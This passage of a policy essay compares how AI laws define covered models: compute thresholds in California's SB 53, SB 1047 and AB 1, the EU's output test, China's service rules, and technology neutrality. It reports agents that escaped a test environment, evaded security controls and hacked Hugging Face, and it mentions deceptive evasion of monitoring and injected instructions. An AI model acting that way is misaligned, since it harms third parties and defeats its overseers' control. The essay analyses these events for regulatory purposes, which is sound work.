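Hooker also objected to using scaling laws to justify a particular number, since they predict when a model will acquire a particular skill much less reliably than they predict its error on text. Nobody had shown that anything special happens at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Hooker recommended that governments, if they used compute at all, set a threshold that moves with the distribution of models and combine it with other measures of risk.

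Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047 that September. He warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

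The two complaints call for different remedies. A law should cover smaller models if they can be dangerous, and it should impose less on large models, or regulate only certain uses of them, if they often do harmless work. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped most of SB 1047's requirements but did not extend coverage to smaller models. An earlier version of the bill had briefly covered the smaller models that worried Newsom in 2024. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's author responded to opposition by removing foundation models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropping independent audits.

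### Claude models below the threshold

The most direct evidence that 10^26 is now too high comes from Anthropic, a company the law was meant to cover. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these were frontier models. McCandlish's post gives no figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot tell how close each one came to the threshold.

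SB 53 therefore requires neither release reports nor accident reports for any of those models, even the ones at the frontier. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but one purpose of the law was to stop depending on companies' goodwill.

In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross that threshold soon. Anthropic may well have crossed it with one or two models, since McCandlish said "most" and not all. But if a company can reach the frontier without crossing the threshold, the threshold doesn't reliably identify frontier models, which is a more serious problem for the law than a small model that does well on a few tests.

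Compute still matters. Models trained with 8 × 10^25 operations are still among the most expensive ever trained, and a threshold somewhat lower than California's would cover them. McCandlish's statement is evidence against a particular threshold, and against leaving any threshold unchanged for three years. It does little to show whether a model trained with a hundredth of that compute could be equally dangerous.

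### The Hugging Face hack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described hundreds of agents that coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. The incident was close to the kind of accident that supporters of frontier-AI laws had warned about, but it apparently did not trigger California's reporting rule.

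According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But in December the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the Assembly's privacy committee, still called it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had met it. Neither statement makes clear whether "threshold" means the amount of harm, compute, or both.

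The statute itself makes the harm definition the likelier obstacle. SB 53 requires a report for four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
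- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The reported damage at Hugging Face was to computer systems and data, not to people, so the first three do not seem to fit. The fourth is more debatable. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out, and lawyers could disagree about whether that exclusion covers agents that began in a test and then left it. They could also disagree about whether a break-in at a software company shows a higher risk of mass casualties.

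All four definitions refer to a frontier model, so the compute threshold would also have excluded the case if OpenAI had trained the models involved with 10^26 operations or fewer. If it used more than that, lowering the threshold would have changed nothing.

California's SB 1047 supports the same conclusion. It had the same 10^26 threshold, together with its cost condition, but a wider reporting duty. Developers would have had to tell the Attorney General about each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model. The definition included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had a much harder time arguing that no report was due, even though the compute threshold was no lower.

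In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### California's November report and AB 1

Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency then wrote a report with advice from four outside experts, which the governor released on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes its recommendations. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and expand incident reporting. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own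 successors and order an emergency shutdown, which LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) also reports.

The governor's summary says that all AI companies must follow the baseline standards. If the legislature took that literally, a compute threshold would determine only which companies face the additional rules. Newsom has defended his veto as "the right decision at the time".

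Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7, 2026. The bill would lower SB 53's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on its text (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would also change SB 53's definition of harm, which probably excluded the Hugging Face hack. CalMatters reports in Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) that the bill would cut the casualty figure from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not cover a hack that hurt nobody, so the bill would separately require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents of this kind.

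Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) would also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. The state would also assign independent evaluators to work inside large developers, defined as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

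Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, supports a lower threshold for deciding which companies must write safety plans and report incidents. The bill's co-sponsors include the California Department of Justice and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. SB 27, a stricter bill from the same day, also uses 10^25, but only for companies that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

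Neither bill can advance before the legislature returns in January. Congress could also intervene. A draft federal bill described by Newsweek would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed the same figure for federal law. Its draft bill, which leaked in October 2026 after the company shared it with some congressional offices, classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had asked to see its earlier proposals as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

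Anthropic's draft bill drew criticism from two directions. Safety advocates mostly objected to its limits on when the government could block a model. Officials could do so only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Critics said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

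David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected instead to how many companies the draft would cover. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models take roughly 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Rules for the most advanced systems would therefore apply to developers of much weaker ones. Large laboratories could more easily afford to comply, so a safety law written by one of them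 might protect it from competition.

Sacks has a point about the trend. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's chip prices. A well-funded startup can already afford that, and the price is falling. A fixed threshold will therefore cover smaller and smaller companies, including some whose models are years behind the best.

But the 10^27 figure does not show that a threshold of 10^25 is too low. If some leading models take 10^27 operations and some Claude models at the frontier take less than 10^26, models of similar ability can differ more than tenfold in training compute, and a threshold just below the largest runs would miss the more efficient developers. And if the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold a year, a developer could match today's 10^27 model with 10^25 operations in about 4.2 years. By then such a model may be harmless because society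 has adapted to it, or it may still be able to help with a biological attack, and a regulator cannot tell which from how far the model is behind the frontier.

How much a law would hurt a startup also depends on the duties it imposes. Under AB 1 the strongest requirements apply only above $100 million in yearly research spending, so a company with one $7 million training run would normally face the lighter set. That answers much of the objection in AB 1's case, but assessing a model for catastrophic risk still takes specialists, and a company with thirty employees may not have any. Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1, rejects the charge of regulatory capture because he thinks the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

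For a duty to notify the state and report serious accidents, a threshold of 10^25 looks better supported than 10^26. Including a harmless model imposes only a small burden, while the higher threshold leaves out models that their own developer places at the frontier. The same evidence would not justify requiring every company above 10^25 to accept a resident evaluator.

### How many models each threshold would cover

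Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025. Heim and Koessler had found four a year earlier. Some of the increase came from Epoch's more complete search, but the largest part came from leading companies, for which training at that scale became ordinary during that year.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed two training-compute thresholds by the end of 2028. It extrapolates from growth in total AI compute and from how developers had divided that compute among training runs. Its 90 percent ranges are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. It also expects the number of models added to rise each year.

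These numbers partly support both sides. A regulator with a few dozen staff could not examine 300 models closely, but it could keep a register of them. There would also be far fewer companies than models, because a large developer releases several models a year. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the count by 2028, a much smaller increase than Sacks's phrase suggests.

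The forecasts assume that developers will keep making their largest training runs larger. McCandlish's disclosure gives a reason to doubt the higher figures for 10^26, since a company that can reach the frontier with less compute may use its chips for other things, such as experiments or serving customers. The law would then cover fewer models and miss more of the capable ones.

### Updating the threshold

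A government can in principle change a compute threshold, which is how defenders answer most of these objections, but California shows how slow that can be. According to the analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but the bill's author removed that power to satisfy opponents. Only a new statute can now change the definition. AB 1 was introduced fourteen months after SB 53 was signed and has not yet had a vote. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold each year, it drops to about a quarter in fourteen months.

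Letting an agency change the threshold would be faster, but it would make the law less predictable. A company planning a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations would want to know whether the threshold might fall to 5 × 10^25 before the run finished. Legislators could address this by applying any change only to runs that begin after a notice period, though the law would then cover slightly fewer models.

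Heim and Koessler mention a relative threshold of one tenth of the largest training run so far, which would rise automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models would pass it each year from 2025 to 2028. Because that number is nearly constant, a regulator could plan its staffing. A startup far behind the frontier would drop out of coverage as the threshold rose, without applying for an exemption.

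But when algorithms improve, a relative threshold rises while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. A model that needed safeguards in 2026 would lose them in 2028 only because other companies had trained larger ones. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. And a relative threshold would not have solved the problem McCandlish revealed. If the largest model took 10^27 operations, as Sacks's comparison implies, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 10^26, where California already has it, and most of the year's Claude models would still fall below it.

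## Rules that name a type of model

A compute threshold applies regardless of what a model does. Under a type-based rule, the legislature names the kind of model that worries it, and developers can often tell from the product whether the rule applies. But "large language model" has no settled legal meaning, so the rule has to describe the models it covers. It can describe them by their output, as the EU has done, by the service a company offers with them, as China has done, or by their training data, as the United States did for about fifteen months to single out biological models.

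### The EU's test of compute and output

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", and a small company reading those words cannot easily tell whether its own model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. The Commission did not think it feasible to list every ability such a model must have, so it chose two features that are easier to check. A model normally counts as general-purpose if:

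- its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP; and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The compute threshold is a proxy for the billion parameters mentioned in the Act's recital. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models of very roughly that size and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The two measures match only loosely. The model with the lowest figure has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the number in the recital, but it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and falls below the threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

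The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the two versions. The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000. Many startups can afford that, so cost alone will not keep the rule narrow, whereas it does for a threshold of 10^26.

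The Commission chose language because models can use it to talk with people, store information and work through problems. In its view, no other form of data, such as images or video, gives a model such broad abilities. It also included image and video generators, despite their narrower abilities, because they can produce such varied content on request.

A model that meets both conditions is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. In exceptional cases, a model that fails one of them can qualify if it proves to be general. The Commission gives nine examples of models that fall outside the definition.

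| Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Does it meet both conditions? | Why it falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a limited range of tasks | 10^22 | No, too little compute | Narrow abilities confirm the result |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes, it generates text | It only transcribes |
| Reading text aloud | 10^24 | Yes, it generates speech | It only turns text into speech |
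| Increasing image resolution | 10^24 | Yes, in the Commission's view | It only enlarges images |
| Repairing damaged images | 10^24 | Yes, in the Commission's view | It only fills in missing parts |
| Music from text prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes, sung lyrics count as speech | It only makes music |
| Sound effects | 10^24 | Yes, it can produce poor-quality speech | It only makes sound effects |
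| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No listed output | Narrow abilities confirm the result |
| Weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No listed output | Narrow abilities confirm the result |

Six of the nine meet both conditions, and the Commission excludes them only because they are narrow. The output test is therefore a quick first check, and hard cases still depend on how general the model is.

The two image-editing examples do not quite fit the Commission's wording. The second condition refers to generating images from text, while a model that sharpens a photograph starts from the photograph. A photo enlarger falls outside either way, but the mismatch could matter to the developer of a large model that uses camera footage to generate video of what might happen next. That developer cannot tell from the examples whether the condition covers the model.

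The EU also counts compute differently at its two thresholds. At 10^25 operations, a developer must include the computation used to generate private synthetic data. At 10^23, only computation that directly adjusts the model's parameters counts. A company that uses 5 × 10^22 operations to generate its own training text and 9 × 10^22 to train on it stays below the lower threshold, though the total of 1.4 × 10^23 would exceed it. Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent.

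The guidelines are not legally binding, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the test as "not an absolute rule". But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to fine providers began on August 2, 2026. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. The basic duties are to document the model for regulators and businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties. A company whose narrow model meets both conditions therefore has to complete some paperwork or explain why the model is not general.

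### China's separate rules

China has no single national AI law, although the government plans to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Its regulators have instead written rules for one kind of service at a time. Four sets of rules affect language models, and all are in force.

| Subject | In effect since | Definition in brief | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
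| Recommendation algorithms | March 1, 2022 | Algorithms that generate, personalize, rank, filter or dispatch, used to provide information online | Let users switch off recommendations |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 10, 2023 | Generative techniques for making text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes | Label content that could mislead the public |
| Generative AI | August 15, 2023 | Services to the public that generate text, images, audio, video or other content | Use lawfully sourced training data |
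| Human-like interaction | July 15, 2026 | Services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction | Offer no virtual partners or relatives to minors |

The definitions overlap heavily. The recommendation rules (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster) list "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms beside those that rank videos or assign jobs to delivery drivers. The synthetic-media rules (*Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022, reproduced in AGORA) include question-and-answer dialogue. Regulators issued these rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On paper, chatbots based on language models fell under two sets of Chinese rules before the government wrote a third for generative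 AI.

So the older rules had wide enough definitions but lacked suitable duties. The generative AI rules address the data that goes into a model, which labels and identity checks do little about. In *China's new AI rules*, Sarah Zhao, a lawyer writing for the privacy association IAPP, gives a similar explanation for this year's additions. She says the earlier rules offered only limited guidance on human-like chatbots and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A type-based law can therefore go out of date even while its definition still covers every new product.

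The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), according to the text in AGORA, set no minimum model size. They apply to anyone who uses a content-generating model to serve the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface, and exempt organizations that develop or use such a model without offering it to the public. The rules therefore cover a student's small poetry generator once it is offered to the public there, but not a company's most powerful model if only its own staff use it.

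That would be a poor way to prevent a catastrophic accident inside a laboratory, but it makes more sense given the aims of the Chinese rules, which require generated content to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and require security assessments of services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people. For those purposes, what the public reads matters more than how capable the model is.

The human-like interaction rules are much narrower. They exclude customer service, factual questions and answers, work assistants, education and scientific research when there is no continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). One language model could run both a companion app that the rules cover and a help desk that they do not. Providers must carry out a safety assessment before adding a companion feature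 to a work assistant, and also when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

It is hard to classify a general assistant that its maker sells for office work but that some people consult every night about their loneliness. The exclusion depends on the kind of interaction, so the maker could not rely on calling the product a work tool. But the definition also requires the service to simulate a person's personality, and a plain, impersonal assistant might not do that, however its users treat it.

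As Latham & Watkins point out, the new rules add to the earlier ones without replacing them. A companion service may have to register its algorithm, verify its users' identities, label its output, check its training data and meet the requirements on emotional dependence. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, described a further set of draft rules for "digital virtual humans", meaning AI-driven characters with a visible body or face. Naming types lets a regulator write duties that fit each product, but companies have to keep checking which definitions their products meet.

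### The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110

The lower threshold in President Biden's order, 10^23 operations instead of 10^26, was a type-based rule. It applied only to models trained using "primarily biological sequence data", meaning DNA, RNA or proteins written as strings of letters.

The word "primarily" creates a gap. Suppose a company trains a general language model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and 5 percent of the training tokens are genetic sequences. By the usual formula, about 2.5 × 10^24 operations went into learning from biological data, 25 times the lower threshold of 10^23. The order would not have required a report, because biology was a small part of the training data and the total was under 10^26. But a specialist laboratory that used 1.1 × 10^23 operations to train a model on crop genomes would have had to report.

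A developer could also have added ordinary text to a biological model's training data until sequences made up less than half of it. The extra text would cost money, but it need not reduce the model's biological ability. The definition concerned sequences, so it left out models trained mainly on chemical structures, including any that might help to design a toxic gas.

Some biological models would also be hard to classify under a law aimed at "language models". They learn much as chatbots do, by predicting missing letters in a sequence, and researchers call them protein language models, but their output is a string of letters that ordinary people can't read. The European Commission treats computer code as text, but none of its nine examples involves a protein model, so a developer would have to argue about how general its model is, rather than whether its output counts as text.

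California's SB 53 has no separate biological threshold, but the order's design shows that drafters can target a type of model because it is dangerous at a small size. This is the opposite of the usual reason for singling out large language models.

### Arguments for singling out language models

In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons that it was very important to cover general-purpose systems in particular, because they could be the most dangerous if misused and their harms were the most uncertain. He also expected stricter oversight to encourage developers to build more specialized systems, which he thought would serve most uses in business, science and medicine.

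This argument centers on the breadth of a general model's abilities. A faulty credit-scoring program treats borrowers unfairly, and a regulator knows to look for that. A general model can also reproduce a copyrighted story, invent a crime and attribute it to a real person, or help a fraudster imitate someone's voice. Wang and colleagues observe that each of these harms falls under a different body of law with its own experts, and that most of these harms rarely arose with task-specific AI.

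But a model can generate text without having broad abilities, as a transcription model does. Bengio said that language models become "much more innocuous" when developers turn them into something specific, so he did not treat language itself as the source of the danger. His argument supports covering powerful general systems of any kind, including a future model that controls many types of robot but generates no text.

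Whether a specialized model keeps general abilities depends on how the developer specialized it. Wang and colleagues still count a model as general-purpose after someone fine-tunes it for a single prediction task, because it relies on what it learned in its original training. A hospital's note-taking assistant may run on a model that can also write malicious software, with only its instructions to prevent it. A system trained only on X-rays has no such ability. If a legislature wants the incentive Bengio described, it should be slow to exempt a model merely because a company sells it for one purpose.

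Of the usual arguments for singling out language models, ease of use has the most to do with language itself. A protein model is of little use to someone who cannot interpret its output, whereas a chatbot will explain a laboratory method to a beginner and answer follow-up questions. Chatbots therefore weaken the protection society gets from expert knowledge being hard to acquire, though Wang and colleagues think the physical obstacles to making a biological weapon probably remain. A chatbot can also operate a specialist program for its user, which makes that program more dangerous too. The argument applies most strongly to models that the public can talk to.

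A further argument is that developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training. Auditors can check a credit-scoring system against known outcomes, but nobody can do this for every task a general model might perform. Evaluators use sets of standard questions instead, and Wang and colleagues report that the results are often a poor guide to how a model performs in real work, partly because fine-tuning or a different prompt can change its behavior markedly. This is a good reason to require continued testing after release for any model that developers train without a particular task in mind, whether on words, images or genes.

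Language models can also act, because most software accepts typed commands or code. A model that writes them can send messages, move files or run other programs. Zhao notes that security research on open-source agents has found stolen credentials, leaks of company data and hidden instructions that trick an agent into unauthorized actions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were a more serious case. The danger depends on the system's permissions. The same model is much safer if it can only reply in a chat window, and an automated trading program can lose a lot of money even though it writes no text. A rule about agents would address this danger more directly than a rule about language models.

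One reason sometimes given for singling out chatbots is their number of users, because a small flaw in a popular one can affect millions of people. A legislature can address that concern by counting users directly, as the Chinese rules on human-like interaction do. Large audiences are also not unique to chatbots, since recommendation algorithms had them long before.

Lawmakers whose real worry is generality still have a practical reason to name language. Anyone can see whether a model produces text, but judging how general it is takes testing, and people may dispute the result. The most general models today all produce language, so producing language works well as a first test. It will work less well if general models without language appear, which is why the Commission left itself room to include them.

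### Objections to naming language models

Many language models are too weak to cause serious harm. The smallest version of GPT-3 took about 2 × 10^20 operations to train, roughly 1/400 of the EU's lower threshold, and it struggled to write a coherent page. A law that covered every language model would apply to it and to thousands of student projects. The EU excludes most of these models by adding a compute condition. China sets no compute condition but exempts models that never reach the public.

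The risk from small models depends on the type of harm. Todd Bailey, another witness before the Canadian committee, called the focus on general-purpose technology "a little bit misguided" (his testimony is also on openparliament.ca). He said smaller models could cause some of the same harms or worse, and were often better than large ones at a particular task. This is plausible for scam messages or fake reviews, since a modest model writes them well enough and costs little to run. Bailey gave no example of a small model that could cause a catastrophe, so his objection is stronger against a size limit in a fraud law than against one in a law like California's.

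Specialized models need their own rules because a rule for general systems cannot cover them. A small model that designs pathogens may be more dangerous than a large chatbot, but neither "language model" nor "general-purpose model" would describe it. Neither term describes facial recognition either, which some state and local governments in the United States have banned because it threatens privacy and can lead to wrongful arrests.

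A law can cover models that mix text with other media more easily than it might seem. The EU's test depends only on whether a model can generate language, among other outputs, so a model that also generates images is still covered. A definition based on training data would be easier to evade. If a statute covered models trained "primarily on text", a developer could avoid it by adding video until text made up 45 percent of the data, even if the resulting model conversed as well as before.

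Design changes are also a problem mainly for definitions that describe how a model works. Most language models predict the next token, but some newer ones draft a whole passage and then refine it. A statute that defined language models by next-token prediction would miss them. Wang and colleagues regard self-supervision as perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models, but a statute based on it could cover BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words and cannot write fluent text. They see billions of parameters and the transformer design as current practice that may change. A definition based on the ability to generate language should outlast all of these, because it describes something users can observe.

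Developers can also design around a definition. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The new crops had similar commercial advantages, and some may have carried equal or greater risks to food safety and the environment. Bailey made the same point with the dry counties of the American South. Shops there may not sell alcohol, so liquor stores cluster just across the county line.

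Bengio and Bailey agree that a definition will steer what developers build, but they disagree about whether the result will be good. A definition is hard to evade when it names something the product needs in order to sell. Seed producers could abandon one technique because farmers cared about the crop, not the method, but a chatbot company cannot abandon language, because that is what its customers pay for. It could more easily keep its training compute just below 10^23, or remove the invented personality from a companion app while encouraging the same attachment.

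### Technical definitions as a last resort

Wang and colleagues, who examine this choice in most detail, recommend that regulators usually target uses and consequences rather than types of model, a preference that lawyers call technology neutrality. They do so even though they find that general-purpose models differ from task-specific AI in four ways that matter to regulators: general-purpose models have no single use for a rule to target, they are harder to evaluate, they raise new legal questions, and several companies may stand between the original developer and the person harmed.

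They argue that a rule for the model itself has to ignore the details that make each use risky, and so ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They criticize SB 1047 on similar grounds, because the bill would have required developers to judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm, even though much depends on what other companies and users later do with it.

Wang and colleagues would use technical proxies such as compute or model size sparingly, and only when three conditions hold:

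1. A rule about uses or harms is demonstrably impractical.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology itself or from the way someone has set it up.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its costs.

They illustrate the first condition with nuclear safety, where the damage from a meltdown is too severe and lasting for regulators to act only after it happens. For the second, they discuss sexual images of real people made without consent. Because image generators can produce these instantly, cheaply and in large numbers, the law might require a filter in the generator as well as punish those who misuse it, though some users get past existing filters. For the third, they cite the argument for banning facial recognition outright, that its dangers far exceed its benefits.

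A rule covering all language models would be hard to justify under the second condition. A biological attack is a severe risk, and punishment after a pandemic would be useless, but the risk comes from particular knowledge and skill rather than from the ability to write. A rule for very capable models or for specialized biological models fits the conditions better. China's human-like interaction rules also meet the conditions fairly well, because the harm the rules address comes from how a company designs a service to keep users emotionally attached.

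The EU's documentation duties are a harder case for Wang and colleagues. A business that builds a medical product on someone else's model needs to know how the developer trained it and where it tends to fail, and often only the developer has that information. A rule about medical uses would apply to the business, which lacks it. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, saying that developers of the original models should not escape responsibility, since they control the core of the system and there are only a few of them. A duty to pass on information therefore seems to require a definition of the model, and the EU's combination of compute, output and exceptions is a reasonable attempt at one.

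For the most serious harms, Wang and colleagues advise regulators to look beyond AI to every step that leads to the damage. A biological attacker has to form the intention, find a method, obtain a genetic sequence, turn it into a living organism, grow and test it, and release it. Regulators should ask what makes each step difficult, which existing laws depend on that difficulty, and whether AI reduces it. A language model may save an attacker weeks of reading at the start but cannot supply a laboratory. Screening by suppliers of dangerous biological materials therefore protects the public whether the plan came from a chatbot, a protein model or a textbook, unless AI finds a method that uses unscreened materials.

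## The case for and against technology-neutral law

When Wang and colleagues recommend rules about uses and consequences, they are defending technology neutrality, a principle European governments have tried to follow for more than two decades. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, cites emissions trading as a typical example, because it gives companies a reason to emit less carbon and lets them decide how.

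If legislators applied technology neutrality strictly to AI, they would write laws about discrimination, fraud or dangerous accidents and never mention language models. Critics reply that some dangers come from the model itself, so a law that doesn't address models won't cover them.

### From telephone networks to internet policy

In the 1990s, European telecommunications law was far from technology-neutral. Fixed telephone, cable and mobile networks had separate rules, and governments imposed a single mobile standard, GSM, partly to create a European market for handsets. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015) uses GSM as an example of regulators pushing a market toward a structure they want. The paper leaves open whether voluntary standards would have worked better.

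Technology neutrality became a principle of EU policy in the late 1990s, according to Ojanen, and entered telecommunications law in 2002. By then different kinds of network were starting to offer the same services, so separate rules for each made less sense. The 2002 directive put them all under one test, in which a regulator identified a market, checked whether any company dominated it, and chose a remedy. In 2009 the EU extended the principle to radio frequencies, so an operator with an old 2G license could ask to run 4G on the same frequencies. The OECD recommended technology neutrality for internet policy in 2011.

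Applying a single test to mobile and fixed-line calls did not produce equal treatment. Regulators generally found that the two were separate markets. They left mobile operators largely free in their dealings with consumers, while the former fixed-line monopolies faced heavy duties.

### Three meanings that can conflict

Reed (2007) complained in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that people used "technology neutrality" in several different senses, and asked whether it was really "as desirable as motherhood and apple pie". Three of those senses matter for AI.

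One idea is that the law should treat conduct online as it treats the same conduct offline, so that fraud by email is as illegal as fraud by post. In another article, which the legal review site Jotwell discusses, Reed separates this idea from technology neutrality itself. Legislators first decide which principles should govern an online activity, then choose among the rules that could implement them. For AI, the equivalent principle is that a machine's decision should meet the same standard as a person's.

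Another idea behind technology-neutral law is that the law should not favor one technique over others that do the same job. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) found this idea in EU telecommunications law, under which regulation may influence a market but the market determines which technologies succeed.

The last is durability. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, considers neutrality most relevant to legislators, who want a law general enough to last and specific enough for people to know what it requires. The right balance depends on such things as the rule's purpose, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. Koops suggests mixing abstract and concrete rules and reviewing them periodically.

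These aims can conflict. One of Koops's test cases is the constitutional right to secret communications. A sealed envelope hides a letter from the people who carry it, but an ordinary email has no similar protection. To make both equally private, a legislature may have to require encryption for email, which would mean naming a specific technique in the law.

Durability can also conflict with freedom to innovate, because a law lasts longer if it covers new products, and inventors often want new products left unregulated. In the documents Ojanen studied, AI companies used "neutrality" to argue for open competition, while civil society groups used it to argue for a law that would keep protecting people as AI changed.

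General wording creates problems for companies too. Maxwell and Bourreau contrast a design standard, which requires a particular component, with a performance standard, which requires only a result. Performance standards generally encourage innovation, but a small company may have to guess which technology will meet them. Companies that don't know whether a law will cover their new product may also delay investing in it.

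Even a definition that names no technology can contain an assumption about how an industry works. The EU's 2002 directive defined a communications service as one that consisted mainly of conveying signals. Internet calling services such as Skype offered customers much the same service as telephone companies but ran on other companies' networks. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) report in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that such services fell outside the definition and escaped some of the duties on telephone companies, which complained until the EU changed the law. However, the Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that the definition covered Skype's paid calls to ordinary telephone numbers.

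In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, the American legal scholar Greenberg disputes the assumption that general wording makes laws last longer and treat old and new technologies equally. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian scholar whose work Ojanen summarizes, distinguishes four problems that new technology causes for law. A new technology may need new rules, people may be unsure how existing rules apply to it, those rules may cover too much or too little, and they may become obsolete. Neutral wording mainly helps with obsolescence. It can make the uncertainty worse, and it does not help when a technology creates a danger that no existing rule addresses.

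### How ChatGPT upset the draft AI Act

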